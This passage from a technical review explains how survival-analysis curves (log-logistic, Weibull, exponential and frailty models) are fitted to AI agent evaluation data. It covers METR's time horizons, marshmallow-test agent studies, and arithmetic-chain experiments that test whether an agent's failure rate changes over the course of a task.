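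A stratified Cox model relaxes part of this assumption by giving each task its own baseline hazard, so the analyst compares agents only within tasks. Bradburn and colleagues describe a stratified log-rank test that works the same way. Tasks that no agent solves add no information to either method.

### Two studies of agents that give in

In two studies from September 2026, the same three researchers apply these tools to agent behaviour. Both studies adapt the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each step, the agent says whether it waits or eats, and eating ends the run. The event is therefore a lapse rather than a solved task, so a high survival curve is good.

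*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* covers eight models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) uses only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with six agents in each of 3,200 trials. Its prompts vary the agent's assigned age and craving for sweets, whether it has to question itself before deciding, and whether it can see what other agents do. Both studies fit the logistic model for steps.

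| | Eight models | Gemini only |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 84,540 | 19,200 |
| Gave in at the first step | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| Waited to the end | 82.4% | 75.9% |
| Restricted mean (steps) | 16.5 | 14.8 |
| Odds ratio: child or adult persona | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Odds ratio: senior or adult persona | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Odds ratio: neutral about sweets or craving them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Odds ratio: must or may question itself | 1.10 | 1.42 |
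| Odds ratio: alone or seeing other agents | 0.99 | 0.78 |

An odds ratio above one means that the condition named first made agents more likely to give in at each step. The personas' large effects may partly reflect good role-play, since an agent playing a child who craves sweets has some reason to eat the marshmallow. When Manakina and colleagues removed both age and craving from the prompts, nearly all agents waited.

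Odds ratios can make small effects sound large. In the Gemini study, acting alone lowered the odds of giving in at each step by 22%, but 76.3% of agents acting alone waited to the end, compared with 75.4% of agents that could see others. Their restricted mean waiting times were 14.95 and 14.65 steps. Required self-questioning raised the odds of giving in at each step by 42% (95% interval 35% to 50%), but it lowered the share that waited to the end only from 77.6% to 74.1%, and the restricted mean from 15.11 steps to 14.49.

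Nearly two-thirds of the final 3.5-percentage-point difference was already present after the first step, when 13.6% of agents required to question themselves had given in, compared with 11.4% of the others. A developer should therefore look first at how the agent handles its first decision. The final rates alone would have shown that required self-questioning did harm, but not when the harm occurred.

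Models also differed in when they gave in. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low hazard throughout, while Gemini and DeepSeek gave in mostly at the start. Llama and Devstral had an early peak and another rise in the last six steps. GPT-OSS-20B and Devstral gave in about equally often, with 1,363 and 1,183 classified cases, but GPT-OSS-20B did so mainly early. If the two models had similar numbers of runs, their final rates would not show this difference. The groupings are rough, though, and the study places Qwen in both the flat-hazard and early-peak groups.

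The study of eight models reports a median of about 17 steps among agents that gave in, which can't be right. If half of these agents lasted at least 17 steps, their average would be at least 8.5. But the restricted mean implies that their average was about 4.6, if waiting to the end counts as 19 steps. The restricted mean and the share that gave in at the first step are more reliable measures of timing.

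The two studies report nearly the same counts of Gemini agents that gave in, so they probably share data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. In one, seeing other agents made Gemini more likely to give in, while in the other it had no detectable effect across the eight models together. A pooled odds ratio near one could mean that seeing other agents has little effect on most models, or that it makes some more likely to give in and others less likely. Separate estimates for each model would show which is true.

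## Fitting survival curves to success by task length

The marshmallow studies recorded the step at which each agent gave in. METR's time-horizon data show only how long each task takes a person and whether the agent solved it, so the analyst has to choose a curve that relates task length to the chance of success. Several curves fit the data about equally well around the 50% horizon, but they give very different estimates of how short a task must be for an agent to succeed 99% of the time, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to rely on the agent.

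### METR's data and curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Most of the others are software tasks that take a person between 1 minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. The team converted continuous scores to pass or fail using a threshold based on human performance.

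For each agent, they fitted

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope. Since e^(−β(log h − log t)) equals (t/h)^β, this is the survival curve given earlier,

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

which statisticians call **log-logistic**. The logarithms here are natural ones. METR's code uses base 2, so an analyst has to divide its coefficient by ln 2 (0.693) and drop the minus sign to get β.

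The odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are four to one, or h × 4^(−1/β). This is a quarter of h when β is 1, and less when β is smaller. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.77 and 1.

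The errors in different agents' horizons are strongly correlated. If the suite contains unusually easy one-hour tasks, every agent's horizon goes up. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend over time than in any single horizon. They found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, when it reached 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3.

The tasks became too easy to measure later models well. METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks, but in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an example from its data in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

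Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new suite adds much longer tasks, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most human times in the new suite are estimates, though, and errors in human times affect horizons more than they affect doubling times, as ErnestScribbler found for the older data.

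### A constant failure rate

If an agent can do an 8-hour task, why can't it do a 16-hour task, which might seem to be just two 8-hour tasks in a row? Ord answers this with the half-life model mentioned earlier. Suppose a task is a chain of n equal subtasks. The agent completes each with probability q, independently of the others, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The chance of success is then q^n. Since n is proportional to the length of the task, this gives the **exponential** survival curve

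S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The subtasks don't need a natural size, as long as the chance of completing an hour of work doesn't depend on how the hour is divided.

With only one parameter, the model predicts every other horizon from the half-life. The horizon for success rate p is

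h × ln p / ln 0.5,

so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considers this close enough given the noise in the data. However, Kwa and colleagues' ratios of four to six are all above the predicted 3.1, and noise alone would be expected to produce some ratios below it. The evidence is weaker than it looks because all the agents attempted the same tasks.

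Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's plots and judged that they fitted roughly as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler and called for a formal comparison.

In the constant-rate model, halving the failure rate doubles every horizon, which would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons double at about the same pace. This isn't strong evidence for a constant rate, because any curve that keeps its shape as h grows also makes the horizons grow at the same pace.

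The chain argument also assumes that an agent that fails a subtask rarely recovers and completes the task. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that an early GPT-4 model repeated failed actions in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for the newer o1. The comparison is rough, because o1 failed on harder tasks, but it suggests that newer agents are better at trying something else after a mistake.

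A constant failure rate doesn't fit human results well either. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. He also notes that pooling people of different abilities would produce the same pattern, even if each person had a constant failure rate.

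### A failure rate that falls with task length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a **Weibull** curve, which adds a shape parameter k to the exponential:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant if k is 1, rises with t if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. With k = 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% each time t doubles. The curve is easy to fit to pass/fail data because log(−log S(t)) is a straight line in log t. The analyst codes failure as 1 and runs a binary regression on log t with a complementary log-log link instead of the logistic one.

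Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Zhao reports that they were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models of the time and about 0.37 for humans.

In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He changed his mind because these results showed k significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, again because the models were tested on the same tasks. Whether a curve fitted across different tasks can reveal the hazard within a single task is a separate question.

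Progress between models came almost entirely from longer horizons, with little change in k. Ord was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. That should mean an unusually low k, but its estimated k was similar to those of other agents. He suspects that the data are too noisy to show much about the shape of any one model's curve.

The log-logistic hazard, (β/t) × (1 − S(t)), also falls as t increases when β is 1 or less. Most of METR's fitted slopes are in that range, so METR's original curve already departed from a constant failure rate.

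Choosing between the log-logistic and the Weibull is harder. Both have two parameters, so neither is more flexible in that sense. Each fitted better for seven of the fourteen models, and the log-logistic had a slight edge overall. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he stresses that the data don't show which is right.

### What the curves imply at 99% reliability

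Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon, h, of 4 hours. The table compares a constant hazard, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and a log-logistic curve with β = 0.83, which makes it as steep as the Weibull at 4 hours. The horizon for success rate p is h × r under a constant hazard, h × r^(1/k) under the Weibull, and h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β) under the log-logistic, where r = ln p / ln 0.5.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
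|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 77 minutes | 45 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 17 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 57 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 99.9% | 21 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

For tasks between 1 and 16 hours, the log-logistic and Weibull curves never differ by more than 4 percentage points, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost five. Ord quotes a factor of 20 from Hamilton's analysis. The factor depends on the fitted slopes, because a steeper log-logistic curve gives a longer 99% horizon.

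The choice of curve also affects forecasts. If the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, the agent's successors will reach a 99% horizon of 4 hours after about 22 months under a constant hazard, 29 months under the log-logistic and 37 months under the Weibull.

The predictions also differ widely for very long tasks. At 40 hours, the predicted success rate is 0.1% under a constant hazard, 6% under the Weibull and 13% under the log-logistic. Under the Weibull, a person with the same 4-hour horizon and Hamilton's human shape of 0.37 would succeed on 20% of these tasks, but on only 91% of one-minute tasks, compared with 97% for the agent. A lower k is therefore neither better nor worse in itself.

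More data could in principle settle which curve is right for short tasks. On one-minute tasks, the log-logistic curve predicts a failure rate of 1.0% and the Weibull predicts 2.6%. Telling these rates apart reliably would take roughly 500 independent tasks of that length, more than twice the 228 tasks of all lengths in METR's suite.

Even 500 tasks might not be enough if some of them are faulty. METR cites faulty tasks as one reason it doesn't report 99% horizons, along with the difficulty of designing very short tasks and timing people on them. All three curves approach 100% as tasks get shorter, but if the scorer wrongly rejects 2% of correct solutions, the measured success rate can never reach 99%. The fitted 99% horizon is then an artefact of the formula.

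METR's tasks of under a minute also differ in kind from its longer ones. They are single steps, while the longer tasks require many, and Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between the two groups. An agent's record on three-second multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of how reliably it would do a small piece of a real project.

### Length as a measure of difficulty

All the survival curves so far treat a long task as one with more opportunities to fail. A long task may instead be harder because it is more likely to contain one very hard step. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Hilton shows that a simple version of this idea leads directly to METR's curve.

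Give the task a number n_T and the agent a number n_M. Draw n_T random numbers for the task, representing the difficulty of its steps, and n_M from the same distribution for the agent. The agent succeeds if its largest number beats the task's largest. Each of the n_M + n_T draws is equally likely to be the largest of all, so the chance of success is

n_M / (n_M + n_T) = 1/(1 + n_T/n_M).

If n_T is proportional to the human time t, this is the log-logistic curve with β = 1. It is also the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for contests such as chess. In that model, the odds that one side wins are the ratio of its strength to its opponent's.

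The argument predicts the slope, which METR's fit leaves free. Hilton ran METR's code and found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 models, 12 of them below 1. He expected values a little below 1, because human times are a noisy measure of n_T and noise flattens the curve. The human slope, 0.56, is further below 1.

Hilton thinks both models are incomplete. The constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors, and his own leaves out failures on steps other than the hardest. He thinks that a combined model would be best but that the data are too noisy to fit its extra parameters.

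Ord replied that comparing two maximums is an odd way to represent a task. He thought it more natural for the agent to face the subtasks one by one, with a different chance of success at each, though he wasn't sure what curve this would produce. If the chances are drawn independently for every subtask, the curve is still exponential, because the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages. The decline is slower only if subtasks within a task are similar in difficulty, so that some tasks are hard throughout and others easy throughout.

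METR's repeated runs show large differences between tasks of similar length, so the time a task takes humans leaves out much of what makes it hard for an agent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks rated between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every such task had a 50% chance of success, six independent runs of a task would all end the same way only 3% of the time.

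If agents fail through occasional slips spread evenly over the work, a developer should be able to help a great deal by checking the work every hour and redoing any hour that contains a mistake. If they fail because one step is beyond them, redoing that step won't help much, and the developer needs a more capable model.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves all assume a simple relation between length and success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight line with

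log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t),

where p is the chance of success, α is the ability of the AI model and f is a smooth curve that can bend but never fall. All the AI models share the same f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR had tried flexible curves before without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model and so had much less data for each curve.

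The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A constant failure rate does not easily explain this. An agent with a half-life of 10 minutes should solve 87% of 2-minute tasks but only 12.5% of 30-minute tasks. A Weibull or log-logistic curve can't reproduce the pattern either, because the hazard would have to fall to near zero during the flat stretch and rise again after 30 minutes. The Weibull's hazard either rises throughout or falls throughout, and the log-logistic's never rises again once it has started to fall. Agents are also unlikely to make almost no fatal errors between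 minute 2 and minute 30 of a long task and then start making them again. A more natural explanation is that METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for AI as its 2-minute ones.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves on task families they had left out of the fit. Their estimates beat a straight-line fit on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and their new estimates for some of those horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

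Where success rate changes little with task length, a small change in success rate moves the 50% horizon a long way. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 52% on 2-minute tasks to 48% on 30-minute tasks, which puts its horizon at about 8 minutes. If a new version gains 2 percentage points at every length, the horizon rises to 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller model that estimates each task's difficulty separately and allows repeated runs to agree more often than expected by chance. They found that all runs had the same outcome for 83% of pairings of an AI model with a task, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent and METR's curve were correct.

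When they plotted the abilities α from this model on a suitable scale, the points nearly matched METR's original horizons, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore rank models and track their progress well even where it converts ability into minutes poorly.

The same problem could return at longer task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a straight line isn't guaranteed beyond the longest tasks they studied, which take people about 30 hours. If METR's newer week-long tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, horizons will rise sharply with little change in ability. If they are much more difficult, horizons will stall even as models keep improving.

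## Testing whether the failure rate changes during a task

METR's success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, and Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. But METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so they can't show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. The same curve can arise if each task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others.

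### How mixing tasks imitates a falling failure rate

Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of completing each hour's worth of human work without a fatal error on an easy task, and a 20% chance on a hard one. Both chances stay the same throughout a task.

| Hour | Hard tasks, as a share of those still going | Pooled chance of surviving the hour |
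|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 55% |
| Second | 18% | 77% |
| Third | 5% | 87% |
| Fourth | 1% | 89% |

As with the pooled hazards in earlier examples, the failure rate drops from 45% to 11% only because the mix of remaining tasks changes.

In data like METR's, this agent would solve 55% of one-hour tasks and 42.5% of two-hour tasks. If its failure rate were constant, it would solve only 0.55², or 30%, of the two-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through the 55% and 42.5% figures has a shape k of about 0.52, which looks like a steeply falling failure rate.

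Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original half-life paper. Simulations in *apparent time dependence and rethinking random effect* suggest that the mistake is easy to make. Each simulated subject had a constant hazard, but the hazards differed between subjects. In 55.5% to 98.5% of runs, a Weibull model that ignored these differences wrongly indicated that the hazard changed over time.

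### What a time-horizon curve can show

To separate the two explanations, Zhao uses a frailty model like the one described earlier, with a multiplier θ for each task's difficulty. The agent's chance of completing a task of length t is then

p = exp(−θ × H(t)), with H(t) = (t/s)^k.

Here s sets the scale and k is the Weibull shape within a task, so a k above 1 means the failure rate rises during the task. The curve METR estimates is the average of p over all tasks of length t.

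Zhao proved that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from a within-task shape k if and only if k ≥ β. For k = β, if θ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average of exp(−θu) is 1/(1 + u). Setting u = (t/h)^β gives METR's curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

The frailty model can't match METR's curve on very short tasks if k is below β. The curve's failure rate on those tasks is about (t/h)^β, which shrinks faster than t^k when k is below β. In the frailty model, each task's failure rate shrinks in proportion to t^k, so the average can't shrink faster than t^k.

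Larger values of k are possible if θ varies more. The required distributions have an infinite mean, but a small share of tasks with enormous failure rates is enough to produce this. Most benchmarks contain some tasks that are far too hard for the agent.

The same rule holds for a Weibull curve. The shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 that Hamilton (2026) found for leading models are therefore only lower limits on k, and the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant failure rates and varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than any of Hamilton's values.

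A quick check is to compare an agent's 80% and 50% horizons. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is at most 1, and the curve doesn't rule out a constant failure rate. A larger ratio would indicate a rising failure rate, because in this model nothing else can produce a β above 1.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same tasks show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent solves 50% of one-hour tasks, it might have a 50% chance on each one, in which case two runs at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. Or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others, in which case both runs would succeed 50% of the time. The more the tasks differ, the more of the curve's slow decline comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, and the less of it comes from a falling failure rate.

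In the frailty model, the chance that two independent runs at a task both succeed is

p² = exp(−2θ × H(t)).

Doubling H(t) has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times as long, since H(2^(1/k) × t) = 2H(t). Averaging over tasks gives Zhao's main formula:

P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

The next table applies it at the 50% horizon, with β = 0.8.

| Failure rate within a task | k | Length at which to read the curve | Both runs succeed |
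|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 2.4 × h | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 2 × h | 36% |
| Rises | 2 | 1.4 × h | 43% |

All three cases have identical curves for single runs. The differences in the last column are small. With two runs on each of 100 tasks of this length, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between k = 1 and k = 2. The full method gains precision by using tasks of all lengths.

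METR's data contain this kind of information, since Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs agree much more often than independent runs with METR's fitted success rates would. To turn that agreement into an estimate of k, Zhao needs several assumptions:

- Runs at the same task are independent of each other. If a server problem makes all the runs in a batch fail together, tasks seem to differ more than they do, and the estimate of k is too high.
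- The distribution of θ is the same at every task length. A benchmark breaks this assumption if, for example, its long tasks come from a different source and are unusually hard for their length.
- The curve for single runs is log-logistic.
- The first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of that length (the prefix assumption).

The Weibull form matters less. Whatever the form of H, if the average failure rate doesn't rise during a task, the task has to be at least twice as long before the probability that one run succeeds falls to the probability that two runs both succeed at the original length. A ratio of the two lengths clearly below 2 is therefore evidence that the failure rate rises, if the other assumptions hold.

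### Why final results can't test the prefix assumption

Suppose an agent solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. If the prefix assumption holds, it gets through the first hour of a two-hour task 80% of the time and, when it does, gets through the second hour 62.5% of the time, so its failure rate rises. But the agent would have the same success rates if it got through each hour of a two-hour task 71% of the time, since 0.71² is about 0.5. In that case, the failure rate would be constant within the task, and both hours would be harder than a one-hour task.

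Whenever success rates fall as tasks get longer, an analyst can draw one survival curve through them and treat every short task as the start of a longer one. Zhao proved that no statistic computed from final results can then show that this assumption is false.

Final results can reveal a violation in a few cases. If longer tasks have a higher success rate, they can't simply be short tasks with more steps added. Repeated runs reveal a few more cases. Suppose an agent always solves half of the 24-step tasks and never solves the rest, but has a 50% chance on every 48-step task. Average success is 50% at both lengths, but adding steps can't turn a task the agent never solves into one it solves half the time. The more likely violation is that longer tasks are harder from the start. This usually goes unnoticed because it only makes success fall faster with length.

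The evaluator can solve the problem with a checkpoint, by preparing a short and a long version of the same task with identical early steps and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed step. If the prefix assumption holds, the two versions should have equal success rates at that step.

The statistical test is simple when the agent attempts each task several times at both lengths. For each task, the evaluator subtracts the long version's success rate at the checkpoint from the short version's. If length has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the evaluator can flip the signs at random and recompute the average many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as large as the observed one.

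### Four experiments with arithmetic chains

Zhao ran this test on chains of simple arithmetic. The prompt gives a starting number x₀ and two lists of coefficients, and the model has to compute

x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

for each step in turn. Every value lies between 0 and 9, and a program can check each step. A 24-step problem is exactly the first half of a 48-step problem.

The four experiments each used 100 new problems, with eight runs per problem at each length. Zhao fixed the designs and main analyses in advance but did not deposit the plans in an outside registry. The table shows how much the success rate on the shared steps fell when the problem was twice as long.

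| Experiment | Model | Lengths (steps) | Drop on the shared steps (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Breakdown by cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

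The prefix assumption failed in every test. The two replication rows come from one experiment. In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, but in only 573 of 800 when the problem had 48 steps. It did worse with the longer version on 65 of the 100 problems and better on 17.

Part of gpt-oss-20b's drop may come from runs without a usable answer. At 96 steps, 69 of its 800 runs gave no answer that the scorer could read, and Zhao counted these as failures. Even if all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps, the drop would be at least 22.8 points.

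With Qwen3-8B's recommended settings, the difference grew from almost nothing at the step 6 checkpoint to 2 points at step 18 and 12.8 points at step 24. Of the runs still correct after step 18, the model failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% when the problem ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. An evaluator who checked only the early steps would have concluded that the prefix assumption was roughly true.

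#### The role of the longer lists

A longer problem has longer lists in its prompt and requires more answers. To separate the effects of the two, Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the values. The request added a sentence to the prompt, so the breakdown includes the effect of that sentence.

| Change | Qwen3-8B: drop (points) | gpt-oss-20b: drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
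| Extra sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More values requested, extra sentence removed | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists account for the whole drop on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. They added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, so the drop isn't a case of a model losing track in a very long text. Qwen3-8B may have had more trouble finding the right entry. It also wrote 42% more tokens, so the longer reasoning could have caused the errors instead. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

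Agent tasks could have the same problem. A task that takes a person a week often comes with a larger codebase and longer instructions than one that takes an hour, and the agent has to work with both from the start.

#### Failure rates within a run

Zhao also tested whether the failure rate rose during a run. If the average failure rate doesn't rise, a model's chance of being right through step 48 is at least the square of its chance of being right through step 24. In the pilot, the average chance through step 48 was 49.5 points lower than the average of that square. It was also lower in the other experiments, though by only 13.2 points for gpt-oss-20b. Errors therefore came faster in the second half on at least some problems. This test compares two points in the same runs, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption.

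When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, its failure rate fell to between 1.4% and 4.6% per six steps. That is about the same as in an ordinary 24-step problem, so the second half wasn't intrinsically harder. Splitting a long task into short ones may therefore help, but someone has to check the intermediate result.

Analysing only final results exaggerated the rise in the failure rate. With the recommended settings, final results on whole problems of different lengths gave a k of 7.45 for Qwen3-8B, while the same method applied to checkpoints within the 48-step runs gave 4.20. The direction of this gap is more reliable than its size, because the method tended to overestimate k in earlier simulations.

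Suppose the within-task shape is k, and making a task c times as long multiplies the failure rate on its early steps by c^η. The total hazard over a whole task grows as length to the power k + η, so the shape estimated from final results is k + η instead of k. For example, a constant failure rate (k = 1) with η = 0.5 would give an estimate of 1.5.

These experiments cover two open models and one kind of artificial problem, without tools or actions. They show that the prefix assumption can fail badly, but not that it fails in METR's tasks. The number of steps in an arithmetic chain is also a different measure from the time a person needs for a software task.

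### Other tests that follow each step

Larger models have this problem too. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) combined several independent tasks in one prompt and found that models, including Claude Opus 5, used far fewer tokens on each task than when they were given it alone. They also made more errors, especially on tasks that normally need long solutions. Less reasoning per task can't fully explain Zhao's results, because Qwen3-8B wrote more tokens per step on the longer chains.

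Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models became less accurate as a task went on. On each turn, the model looked up a number in a list and added it to a running total. To find out why accuracy fell, the team edited the record of earlier turns. Even when that record was fully correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level. Adding wrong answers to the record lowered accuracy further, except in models that reason before they answer.

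Only the decline with a correct record is directly relevant to the hazard of a first error, since no errors precede the first one. Small, repairable mistakes can still raise an agent's hazard of a later fatal error.

Whether the failure rate rises may also depend on what each step requires. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models processed a long series of records, and each step had three parts. Errors in recognising repeated records became more common as the series went on. Errors in processing the current record stayed about as frequent, and the models made no counting errors. A single k for the whole task would average over these differences.

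### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the repeated-run method to the two public releases of METR's data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. The releases share 155 tasks, so agreement between their results isn't independent confirmation.

There was no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. Across 626 combinations of a model and a set of analysis choices, no 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1. The combinations reuse the same runs, so they amount to far fewer than 626 independent tests. Failing to find a decline also doesn't prove that there is none.

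There was some evidence that the failure rate rises during a task for the strongest models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes). The table shows how many models have an interval for k entirely above 1.

| Runs or tasks used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
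| Only tasks of up to 4 hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not available | 0 of 6 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate of k is about 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4. Pairs of runs from different batches are safer to use because they can't have shared a temporary fault. Using only those pairs hardly changes the estimate, but the lower end of the interval falls to 0.95. Zhao found no sign that runs in the same batch agreed more often than other runs, but the test would usually have missed a modest correlation.

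The last two rows of the table are the most worrying. Nine of the ten models in the newer release show a rising failure rate when the analysis combines tasks with measured and estimated times, but none does when it uses either group alone. This is partly because smaller groups of tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates of k also change. The median k among all eligible models is about 1.5 for the full set, 1.3 for tasks with measured times and 1.0 for tasks with estimated times. Part of the apparent rise may therefore come from combining two groups of tasks that differ in difficulty.

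Random errors in the human times are less likely to cause a false rise, because they tend to make k look too small. A rough correction for these errors increased the estimated k for each of the strongest models.

All these estimates rely on the prefix assumption. The longer arithmetic chains were harder than the shorter ones by the later steps they shared. If METR's longer tasks are similarly harder, but from the start, the true k is lower than the estimates. The data are therefore a poor basis for claiming that agents become more or less reliable as a task goes on.

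An anonymous paper under review, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact* (2026), independently reached a similar conclusion. According to Zhao, it uses repeated runs to estimate the distribution of task difficulty without assuming a formula for it, and finds values of k above 1 in METR's data. It also assumes that difficulty has the same distribution at every task length, and states that such data can't test this assumption. Because both papers analyse METR's runs, their agreement mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on one estimator.

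#### Dropping tasks that all or no models solve

Evaluators sometimes remove tasks that every model solves, because they no longer distinguish between models, or tasks that no model solves, because they may be faulty. Removing either kind can bias k. Runs agree most on these tasks, so the remaining tasks seem to differ less from one another than the full set did. Analysts then attribute too much of the curve's slow decline to a falling failure rate.

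In Zhao's simulations, this filtering raised the estimate of 1/k by 0.15 to 0.32, while the unfiltered estimates were nearly unbiased. If the true k were 1, an error of that size would give an estimate between 0.76 and 0.87, so an agent with a constant failure rate would seem to become more reliable during a task.

Filtering can also change the success rate a lot. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected subtasks in simulated web services. There were 18 chains, out of 226, that no model passed, including two of the eleven with 20 subtasks. Leaving out those two raises the average pass rate on 20-subtask chains from 61% to 74%. The grader checked steps that the instructions didn't mention, which is a reason to leave these chains out. But a reference solution passed each of them, so they may just be very hard. Wan and colleagues sensibly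 report both figures.

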